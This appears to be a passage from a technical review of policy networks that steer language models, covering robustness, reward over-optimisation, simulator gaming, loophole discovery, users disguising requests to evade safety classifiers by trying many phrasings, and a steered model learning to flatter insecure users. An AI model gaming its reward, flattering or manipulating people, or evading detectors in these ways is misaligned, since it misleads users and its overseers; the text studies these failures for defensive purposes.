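Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the right strategy isn't available by removing one strategy at a time from a trained planner's list, so that it had to use its second-ranked strategy. The planner had seven billion parameters and the model it guided had half a billion, whereas the planner is usually the smaller of the two.

| Accuracy | All strategies | No self-reflection | No decomposition | No sub-planning |
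|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.2% | 36.9% | 42.8% | 44.8% |
| HumanEval (code) | 40.2% | 32.3% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.9% | 31.3% | 34.5% | 44.1% |
| TheoremQA | 38.7% | 30.0% | 32.8% | 36.9% |

The guided model was apparently not frozen in this test. Its scores with all strategies available match those of the model that Chen and colleagues trained jointly with the planner, so this setup fails the third part of the three-part test. A model trained to depend on self-reflection may lose more points without it than a frozen one would. Planners also chose self-reflection more than any other strategy, so removing it changed the most decisions, and nobody retrained the planner to work without it. The losses of 8 to 13 points therefore probably overstate what a frozen model would lose if self-reflection had been absent from the start.

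None of PPDPP's eight strategies is for holding a boundary. If a user demands something the helper shouldn't give, the network can ask, reassure or chat, but more training wouldn't teach it to decline.

### A state that leaves something out

Suppose two people send the same message about losing a job, but one wants advice and the other wants sympathy. If the network's only input is that message, it has to treat them the same way. If 60% of people who send it want advice, the most accurate policy is to give everyone advice, which is wrong 40% of the time. More training data can't lower that error rate, but asking people what they want can.

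No study seems to have tested this directly by hiding part of a conversation from a trained policy network and measuring how much worse it steers. SteerScope offers an indirect comparison. S-PSR is the version of A-PSR that acts at one layer, and its gate reads the current activation. ReFT-r1 and RePS also learn interventions at that layer, but they have no such gate. S-PSR had the highest overall gain of the three on Gemma-2-9B (0.93, against 0.88 for RePS and 0.58 for ReFT-r1) but the lowest on Gemma-2-2B (0.32, against 0.63 and 0.45). The methods also learn differently, so this comparison can't isolate the value of the gate, but it shows that reading the context doesn't guarantee better steering.

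### Situations unlike the training data

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on unfamiliar input by giving them the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, using the steering strengths that had worked in English. The last column shows how much of the overall gain remained.

| Gemma-2-2B | Relevance lost: English | Other languages | Fluency lost: English | Other languages | Gain kept |
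|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 57% |
| Difference of average activations | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 46% |
| FLAS | 1.06 of concept gain fell to 0.47 | | | | 43% |

HyperSteer is the most worrying case for a developer. It added as much of the concept in the new languages as in English, about 0.80, but its answers drifted from the question and became much less fluent. A developer who checked only for the wanted trait would have found nothing wrong. FLAS's failure was easier to see because the concept itself faded. Steering held up better on the larger model, where HyperSteer kept 76% of its gain and FLAS 70%, while A-PSR and the written prompt kept about 95% each.

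The maths planner had a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues took planners trained on mathematics and trained them further on programming exercises. The updated planners raised accuracy on a separate set of programming problems by 17 to 24 points, with no further training of the models they steered. The original planners' guidance for code had evidently been far from the best possible. The extra training lowered accuracy on mathematics by at most 0.8 points.

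### A different base model

Developers often replace base models, and whether the policy network still works with the new one depends largely on what it outputs. The maths planner outputs strategies in words, which any language model can read. A planner built on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on MATH from 77.0% to 83.7%. A Llama planner with one billion weights raised it to 83.2%, so using a planner from a different model family did no obvious harm.

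A network that changes activations is specific to the model it was trained on. Yang and colleagues needed a separate HyperSteer network for each Gemma model. Retraining with the same method on a different model can also give very different results. SSV, a learned vector with no gate, had an overall gain of 0.36 on the smaller Gemma but only 0.06 on the larger one, while S-PSR's gain rose from 0.32 to 0.93. The best strength for ReFT-r1 rose from 1.0 to 1.6.

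Part of the difference between the two models' results may come from the depth at which the steering was applied. The researchers steered both models at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% of the way through the larger. A developer who changes the base model should expect to choose the layer and strength again, then repeat the tests for side effects.

### Too weak or too strong

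SWAI shows that the useful range of steering strengths can be narrow. When An and colleagues added 1.0 to the favoured tokens' scores, 64.7% of texts reached the right reading level. This rose to 84.5% at 1.5, then fell at 2.0 and 2.5. The researchers conclude that the setting doesn't need careful tuning for each task, but this is hard to reconcile with the difference of about 20 percentage points between 1.0 and 1.5.

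Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, help explain why strong steering spoils the text. They altered single numbers within an activation of Llama-2-7B-chat and increased the change up to 100,000-fold. As the change grew, the model's next-word probabilities settled into a fixed pattern that depended on which number was altered. This agrees with the formula for steering just before the output. At extreme strengths, the word most aligned with the steering vector takes all the probability regardless of context, which naturally leads to repetition.

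Their experiments also suggest that steering could do less damage by changing fewer numbers. A steering vector changes thousands of numbers together, and some of those changes help while others hurt. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the unsteered model got 70.5% right. Steering a group of 128 numbers with the better of two existing methods raised this to 73.7%, and changing just one number in the group raised it to 74.5%. That lead is small, and 74.5% was the best result among the 32 numbers the researchers tried, so it is probably partly due to luck.

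Feng and colleagues built a method, AUSteer, that selects the most useful numbers across the model to change. In SteerScope, it didn't raise the concept score, which fell by 0.01 on both models. The method may not suit the task. AUSteer multiplies existing numbers, which could strengthen a tendency towards the right answer but may not introduce an unrelated subject. Yang and colleagues also let it change only ten numbers, while Feng and colleagues used up to 100.

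Getting the strength right doesn't help if the policy network picks the wrong trait. When An and colleagues used SWAI to generate elementary text but gave it the word scores for advanced text, accuracy on the elementary level fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. The wrong scores effectively steered the text toward the advanced level, whereas shuffled scores mostly removed the steering effect. A policy network that mistakes a child for an expert would likewise make the text too advanced.

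### When the model undoes the steering

A base model sometimes returns to its task while it is still being steered away from it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain ordinary things while pushing their activations towards an unrelated subject. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while pushing it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. The push was still active, and the new answer contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

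Models rarely restarted their answers under steering. Llama-3.3-70B restarted 7.4% of its answers, and about half of those restarts improved the answer, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. The count includes only corrections that the model announces, not cases where it returns to the subject without saying so.

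Recovery also depends on how strong the steering is. Weak steering causes no errors to correct, and very strong steering makes the model repeat itself. McKenzie and colleagues found the most recoveries at a strength just below the one that reduced the average first-attempt score to 30 out of 100.

Earlier work by Lindsey (2025) suggests that models can sometimes detect changes to their activations. Here, though, the model seems to correct itself mostly in response to its own off-topic text. Given an off-topic opening, an unsteered model tried to correct itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of these attempts succeeded. The steered model tried only 2% to 3% of the time and succeeded in about half of those cases, so steering made it harder for the model to detect the problem and to fix it.

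Something inside the model may still help it stay on the subject after it corrects itself. McKenzie and colleagues compared text written after a natural correction with text written after an on-topic opening of the same length, under the same steering. The text after a natural correction improved about twice as much, so recent on-topic text explains only about half of the recovery. They also found 26 internal features linked to self-correction. Switching these off cut the share of restarted answers from 7.4% to 5.5%.

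A developer can cause this resistance by accident. Adding an instruction to get back on track after going off-topic raised the recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. Many system prompts contain a similar instruction, and a policy network trained without such a prompt could lose some of its effect when deployed with one. Changes of style may provoke less resistance because the answer can stay on the same topic. Steering towards refusal or compliance is more likely to conflict with what the model has already written. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one model that reasons before answering, the reasoning can help restore a refusal that steering was meant to remove.

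## How can the steering be gamed?

A policy network can learn to raise its reward without producing the behaviour its designers wanted. Researchers have measured this often, though mostly in whole language models trained by reward. A user can also write messages that lead the network to choose the wrong action, but this remains almost untested for networks that steer style.

### A rising score and falling approval

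Suppose a developer wants comforting replies and uses a classifier's score as the reward. The policy network sets how many sympathetic phrases go into each reply. People like one or two but find five insincere. The classifier learned from ordinary conversations, where almost nobody uses five, so its score keeps rising:

| Sympathetic phrases | Classifier score | Readers who approve | KL divergence from base model |
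|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 65% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 70% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 60% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 35% | 2.0 |

A network trained on the classifier alone settles on five phrases, and readers like the result less than the unsteered text. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the range in which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward. Here, the proxy reward is the classifier's score, the true reward is readers' approval, and everything past two phrases is over-optimisation.

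A KL penalty changes how many phrases the network uses. If training maximises the classifier score minus λ times the divergence, the best choice is three phrases at λ = 0.1, two at λ = 0.3 and one at λ = 1. Approval peaks at two phrases, but the developer can't tell that from the classifier's scores and has to ask readers.

### How over-optimisation grows

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements. Asking people to rate enough text would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion weights instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model's replies against a small reward model and tracked the large one's score, which they call the gold score.

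The gold score rose and then fell. This happened when reward training changed the language model's weights, and also when a program simply wrote n drafts and kept the one with the highest proxy score. For the second method, called best-of-n, the gold score follows

R = d · (α − β · d), with d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

where α measures how much optimisation helps at first and β how quickly the harm builds up. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when the program picks from about 148 drafts. It is 0.95 with 1,000 drafts and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

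Part of the loss comes from noise. If a classifier's score is the true quality plus an error, the highest-scoring reply gets its score partly from quality and partly from luck. When quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, a reply that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average. Noise of this kind only shrinks the gain. Quality falls only if the classifier gives higher scores to something people dislike, such as a fifth sympathetic phrase in the same reply.

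Larger reward models and more training data improved the gold score. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. That threshold may be different for judgements of style, but a developer with a few hundred ratings of warmth should be cautious about optimising hard against a reward model trained on them.

In the experiments, a KL penalty did no more for the gold score than stopping training earlier, as in the example with the phrases, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. They also found that reward training uses much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so divergence can't be used to compare over-optimisation across methods. By their formula, picking the best of 256 drafts has a divergence of about 4.5. The steering vectors of Entesari and colleagues reached 48 with the penalty, but this doesn't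 mean that the steered text is ten times as over-optimised.

The gold score itself comes from a model, and the small reward models shared that model's architecture and learned from its choices. A real classifier and real readers may disagree in ways that this set-up could not produce. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

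### Choosing among drafts

Several of the systems described earlier, including RLPrompt with its 32 candidates, generate many drafts and pick the highest-scoring one. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to an auction in which the winner is usually the bidder who most overestimated the item. The more drafts a program scores, the more likely it is to pick one that the classifier overrates.

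The "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem shows that, for best-of-n and similar methods, the true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. The name overstates the result, because the true reward may improve steadily. It may also decline steadily if the classifier is bad enough. Because there is at most one turning point, a developer who has true ratings for a sample of replies can search for the best setting without worrying that a second, higher peak lies further on.

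A developer can select less aggressively by choosing among the drafts at random, with each draft's probability proportional to exp(λ · score). Here a larger λ means stronger selection, the reverse of its role in the penalty. If two drafts score 0.9 and 0.8, the higher-scoring one is chosen 73% of the time at λ = 10 and almost always when λ is very large. Khalaf and colleagues built an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the best λ or number of drafts, but it needs true scores as well as the classifier's, so the developer must have some independent measure of quality.

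A short list of actions also limits how far the text can drift. With eight strategies, a network's KL divergence from random choice is at most log 8, about 2.1 nats, per turn, which it reaches by always picking the same strategy. The text can't drift any further than that either. The 64 continuous numbers in Dialogue Action Tokens have no such limit. But even with a short list, ordinary text can still carry out a bad policy. PPDPP had only 11 bargaining moves to choose from, and with practice it still got a better price but made fewer deals.

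### Gaming the simulated user

Even a reward based on facts can be gamed if a language model plays the user. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, trained language models as customer service agents that talk to a simulated customer and update records in a database. The reward compares the final database with the correct version, so charming the customer earns no reward by itself. But the customer supplies information that the agent needs, so the agent may learn phrasings that draw extra hints from that particular simulator.

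The researchers tested whether a predictable simulated customer makes this worse. They varied the simulator's temperature, the number by which the model divides its scores for possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. If one token scores 1 point higher than the only alternative, the model picks it 73% of the time at a temperature of 1.0 and more than 99.99% of the time at 0.1. A simulated customer at 0.1 therefore answers the same question in nearly the same words every time.

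Two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models trained with a customer played by DeepSeek-V3.2, one with the customer's temperature set to 0.1 and the other with it set to 1.0. The model with the more predictable customer, at 0.1, earned higher rewards and reached them sooner, which a developer would normally take as a sign of better learning.

They then tested both models on a separate customer-service benchmark, using different language models to simulate the customer. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, the score of the model trained at 0.1 rose and then fell. On retail tasks, it peaked at around 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the simulator used in training, the same model's score stayed high throughout, so a developer who tested only with that simulator would have missed the drop. With GPT-4.1, the model trained with the varied customer held steady or kept improving,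 and eventually overtook the other model.

The drop shows that the first model had become too specialised to one partner, but not how this happened. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model learned to elicit favourable answers, but they include no conversations in which it does so, and their result curves seem to come from one run per setting. The experiment also trained a whole language model, whereas a policy network with eight strategies has fewer ways to exploit a simulator's phrasing. It could still learn that a particular simulated patient calms down whenever it hears reassurance.

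Their main result has a related weakness, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and the final test. The finished 32-billion-weight model succeeded on 79.5% of tasks in that test, compared with 40.7% before training. The training temperature was 1.0, which their experiment suggests is the safer setting, but a test with GPT-4.1 as the customer would still have been more convincing. Three of the six rival training methods in the comparison had such a test.

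### Can a model predict its simulator's verdict?

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues asked whether a trained model had found weaknesses in a set of rules or had only learned what its simulator rewarded.

Researchers built 72 simulated environments around rules such as airline ticketing conditions or drug patent law. A language model writes a plan for scoring as many points as possible, and a second model, Gemini-3-flash, identifies the actions in the plan and scores them. For 32 of the environments, the researchers removed amendments that had closed loopholes in real regulations. Through reward training, the model rediscovered 61% of those loopholes, although its instructions never mentioned loopholes. In the airline case, one plan included booking a cheaper flight that continues past the destination and getting off at the stopover.

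A test for simulator hacking used 441 pairs of plans written for identical prompts, where one plan had earned points and the other had not. The model was given each pair in both orders and asked which plan would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time overall, 66.0% when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it was mostly picking whichever plan it read first.

Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the plans exploit the rules and not the simulator's preferences. The test is weaker than it looks, because a policy gradient makes rewarded actions more likely whether or not the network could have predicted the reward. PPDPP's small classifier couldn't answer a question about what will score well, but it could still learn to favour a strategy that its judge overrates.

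Amendments made by real institutions are better evidence than the simulator's results. About 91% of the strategies found through reward training matched an amendment that a real institution had made or had to make, so most exploited genuine weaknesses. Gemini-3-flash did this matching too, but human annotators agreed with it on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. They also accepted about 90% of its judgments about which actions a plan contained.

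The result needn't conflict with LOGIGEN's. In the main experiment, the model wrote only 60 plans per environment and never conversed with the simulator, so it had little chance to learn the simulator's quirks, whereas the customer-service models talked with theirs for hundreds of training steps.

The study also tested defences in three of the environments. Without defences, training recovered 70% of the loopholes. A KL penalty made only a marginal difference. Lowering the temperature of the model in training to 0.3 reduced the figure to 57% by making its plans less varied. (In LOGIGEN, more variety helped, but the temperature there was the simulator's.) The penalty's weak effect makes sense if a loophole, such as giving an insincere compliment, takes only a few ordinary sentences to describe, because a penalty on drift discourages strange text.

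Closing loopholes one at a time also worked poorly. After each successful exploit, the program added a rule against it, but later plans often kept the same mechanism while satisfying the rule's wording. Similarly, penalizing the phrase "I'm here for you" in emotional support would probably produce another stock phrase. The model also could not reliably identify its own exploits. When the researchers asked it to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged 37% as exploitative.

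### Simulated users and real ones

A policy network can do well with every available simulator and still fail with people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured this gap by training copies of a three-billion-parameter assistant with reinforcement learning, changing only the simulator. One copy was trained with a language model prompted to act as a user, which is the usual method. Another was trained with a model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

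In a study with 283 participants, people carried on a writing task with two assistants side by side and picked the better reply at each turn. The table sets their choices beside the automatic scores:

| | Before training | Trained with role-player | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with role-player, out of 100 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
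| Score with a second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| Wins over untrained assistant, other judges | n/a | 55.4% | 68.4% |
| Wins over untrained assistant, people | n/a | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-player gained 20 points when tested with that role-player, but showed no measurable gain with people. With a different simulator, the gain fell to 12 points, which revealed only part of the problem because the language models that scored those conversations had also supplied the training reward. With three different judges and a benchmark built from real conversations, the assistant won only 55.4% of comparisons. A developer therefore needs to change both the judge and the simulated user when testing. PPDPP's tests changed neither, using GPT-3.5 as the helper, patient and judge.

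Making the role-player more varied, by starting from people's real opening messages and adding personas such as an impatient user, raised wins on the benchmark from 55.4% to 61.3%. Replacing the role-player with a larger, newer model brought no significant further gain. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator, however, raised wins to 75.0%.

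The gap matters more for style than for many other skills. On the benchmark, the two trained assistants differed most in creative writing, by 12.9 percentage points. They did not differ significantly in mathematics or programming, where problems have right answers and the user's manner has little effect on success.

These results are limited evidence about policy networks. The training changed the assistant's own weights, the fine-tuned simulator had an advantage on a benchmark drawn from the same collection of conversations, and 58.1% is a modest win. The participants were writing blog posts and personal statements, and someone in distress may differ from a role-player even more than they did. For emotional support, a developer could fine-tune a simulated patient on the help-seekers' messages in ESConv, though its 1,040 training conversations are few compared with the collection used here.

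### When a user misleads the network

The user writes most of the policy network's input and can therefore influence which style it chooses. This is harmless when the message is sincere, but someone can game the network by wording a message so that it misclassifies the situation, for example by presenting a harmful request as a harmless one or by feigning distress to get a sympathetic reply where a firm one is needed. The misleading text may also come from a third party, if the user pastes in an email or a web page.

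A classifier can be accurate on ordinary text and still fail when someone tries to game it, because it learns whatever separates its training examples. Suppose 95% of the harmful prompts in training contain alarming words and only 5% of the harmless ones do. A classifier that relies only on those words is 95% accurate on similar prompts, but it misses every harmful request worded without them. It also refuses harmless questions that contain them, which is the over-refusal that PatchBench measured.

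Repeated attempts make a detector easier to evade. Suppose a detector misses one in 1,000 phrasings of a harmful request. A test with 450 prompts would probably find no errors, but a person who tries 1,000 phrasings has a 63% chance of finding at least one, if the errors are independent. This exploits the detector's errors in the same way as best-of-n, except that the user does the selecting. Average accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor measure of safety against someone who keeps trying.

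Published tests of the refusal networks don't measure how well they resist attacks adapted to them. Weighted Activation Steering used jailbreak prompts that people had written to get past ordinary models, without knowing that a second network would read them. Korbak and colleagues did run a search that adapted to their tagged model, and it was still making progress when it ended.

The harm from a wrong choice depends on what the network can do. If it can only add caution, as in Weighted Activation Steering, an attacker who misleads it removes the extra protection, but the base model keeps whatever safety training it already had. A network that could also push the base model towards compliance would give an attacker something new to exploit. Where safety is at stake, it seems wise to let the network make the model more careful than usual but never less. If the network chooses from a short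 list of written strategies, the developer can read every option in advance and remove any that would be dangerous in the wrong situation.

A second check on the finished reply also helps, because someone who has disguised a request still has to get the harmful answer past it. If each check independently missed one case in 1,000, both would miss one in a million. But two classifiers trained on the same data will miss many of the same cases, so the real figure would be higher. Operators can also use logs of the network's actions to detect attempts. An account that sends 200 versions of one request while the steering strength falls from 0.9 to 0.1 looks different from one that asks ordinary questions.

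### When does comfort become manipulation?

Emotional steering is meant to change how someone feels, so influence alone doesn't make it manipulation. It could reasonably be called manipulation when it works in a way the person would reject if they could see it. By that standard, it is fine to reassure a student that one failed exam won't end their career, but it is manipulative to choose the same warm words because they keep lonely users online longer. A reader couldn't tell the two apart from the reply alone, because they differ in what the reward measured.

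Approval is risky to measure. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that models trained on human preferences become flattering and long-winded. RLVER might create the same pressure, since it rewards a model for the simulated user's final emotion score. Its prompt tells the model that it is chatting with a friend and that its goal is to improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer.

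During training, praise became more common and raised the score more. In the best version, deep empathy became more than eight times as frequent. This category includes restating the person's problem and looking for a hidden intention. Wang and colleagues call the result genuine empathy and write that the reward kept the model from low-effort shortcuts such as giving advice. But praise takes no more effort than advice, and the reward doesn't measure whether the person deserves it.

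The researchers also argue that the model didn't hack its reward, since its higher scores did not simply come from longer replies. That rules out padding, but the model could still have raised its scores through flattery. By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, and it also labelled the strategies used in each reply. None of this shows that the model manipulates people. Its advice, though still rare, went from lowering the simulated user's mood to raising it, which suggests that the model learned something about when to give advice. But a simulated user has no life outside the conversation, so this setup can't measure the harm that bad comfort could do there.

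A policy network adds a particular danger because it can treat people differently. Suppose 95% of users approve of honest replies 70% of the time and of flattery 50% of the time. The other 5%, who are unusually insecure, approve of honesty 40% of the time and of flattery 90% of the time:

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Flatter everyone | 52.0% |
| Be honest with everyone | 68.5% |
| Flatter only the insecure users | 71.0% |

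Training on approval would favour honesty if the network had to treat everyone alike, but a network that can recognise insecurity in the conversation learns to flatter the people most affected by flattery. It can do this because it responds to context, which is the reason for using a policy network. Average approval rises by 2.5 points, so a developer who saw only that figure would think the network had improved.

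The base model's safety training may not prevent the steering from being gamed. In the study of loopholes, models often refused when asked outright to find and exploit a loophole, but almost never when asked to score points, even though the resulting plans did the same thing. Similarly, a base model that would refuse to manipulate a lonely user might obey "reassure them" on every turn. Each instruction is harmless alone, but together they keep the person from getting any other help. Some instructions are harmful even alone. For example, PPDPP's list includes self-disclosure. A human helper who has lost a job can honestly say so to someone in the same position, but the same sentence is false when a language model writes it.

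One remedy is to score the conversation against what the person wanted beforehand. In the study by Suh and colleagues, the judges rated each conversation against the user's original goal, which the assistant could not see. A network rewarded this way receives less reward for making users feel good about abandoning their goal. This doesn't remove the problem, since people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and for some users flattery is the goal from the start.

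Logs are more useful here than against attackers, provided that people can read the actions. In the example with insecure users, a log would show flattery in every conversation with one group and in none with the other, which no average would reveal. RLVER had to use another language model to label its model's replies to find out which strategies it was using. A network that picks from a list leaves an exact record of its choices. However, the base model may not follow those choices, as when Llama-3.3-70B abandoned an answer under steering and started again. If the network output 64 numbers instead, the log would be just as complete, but someone would first have to work out which numbers mean flattery.
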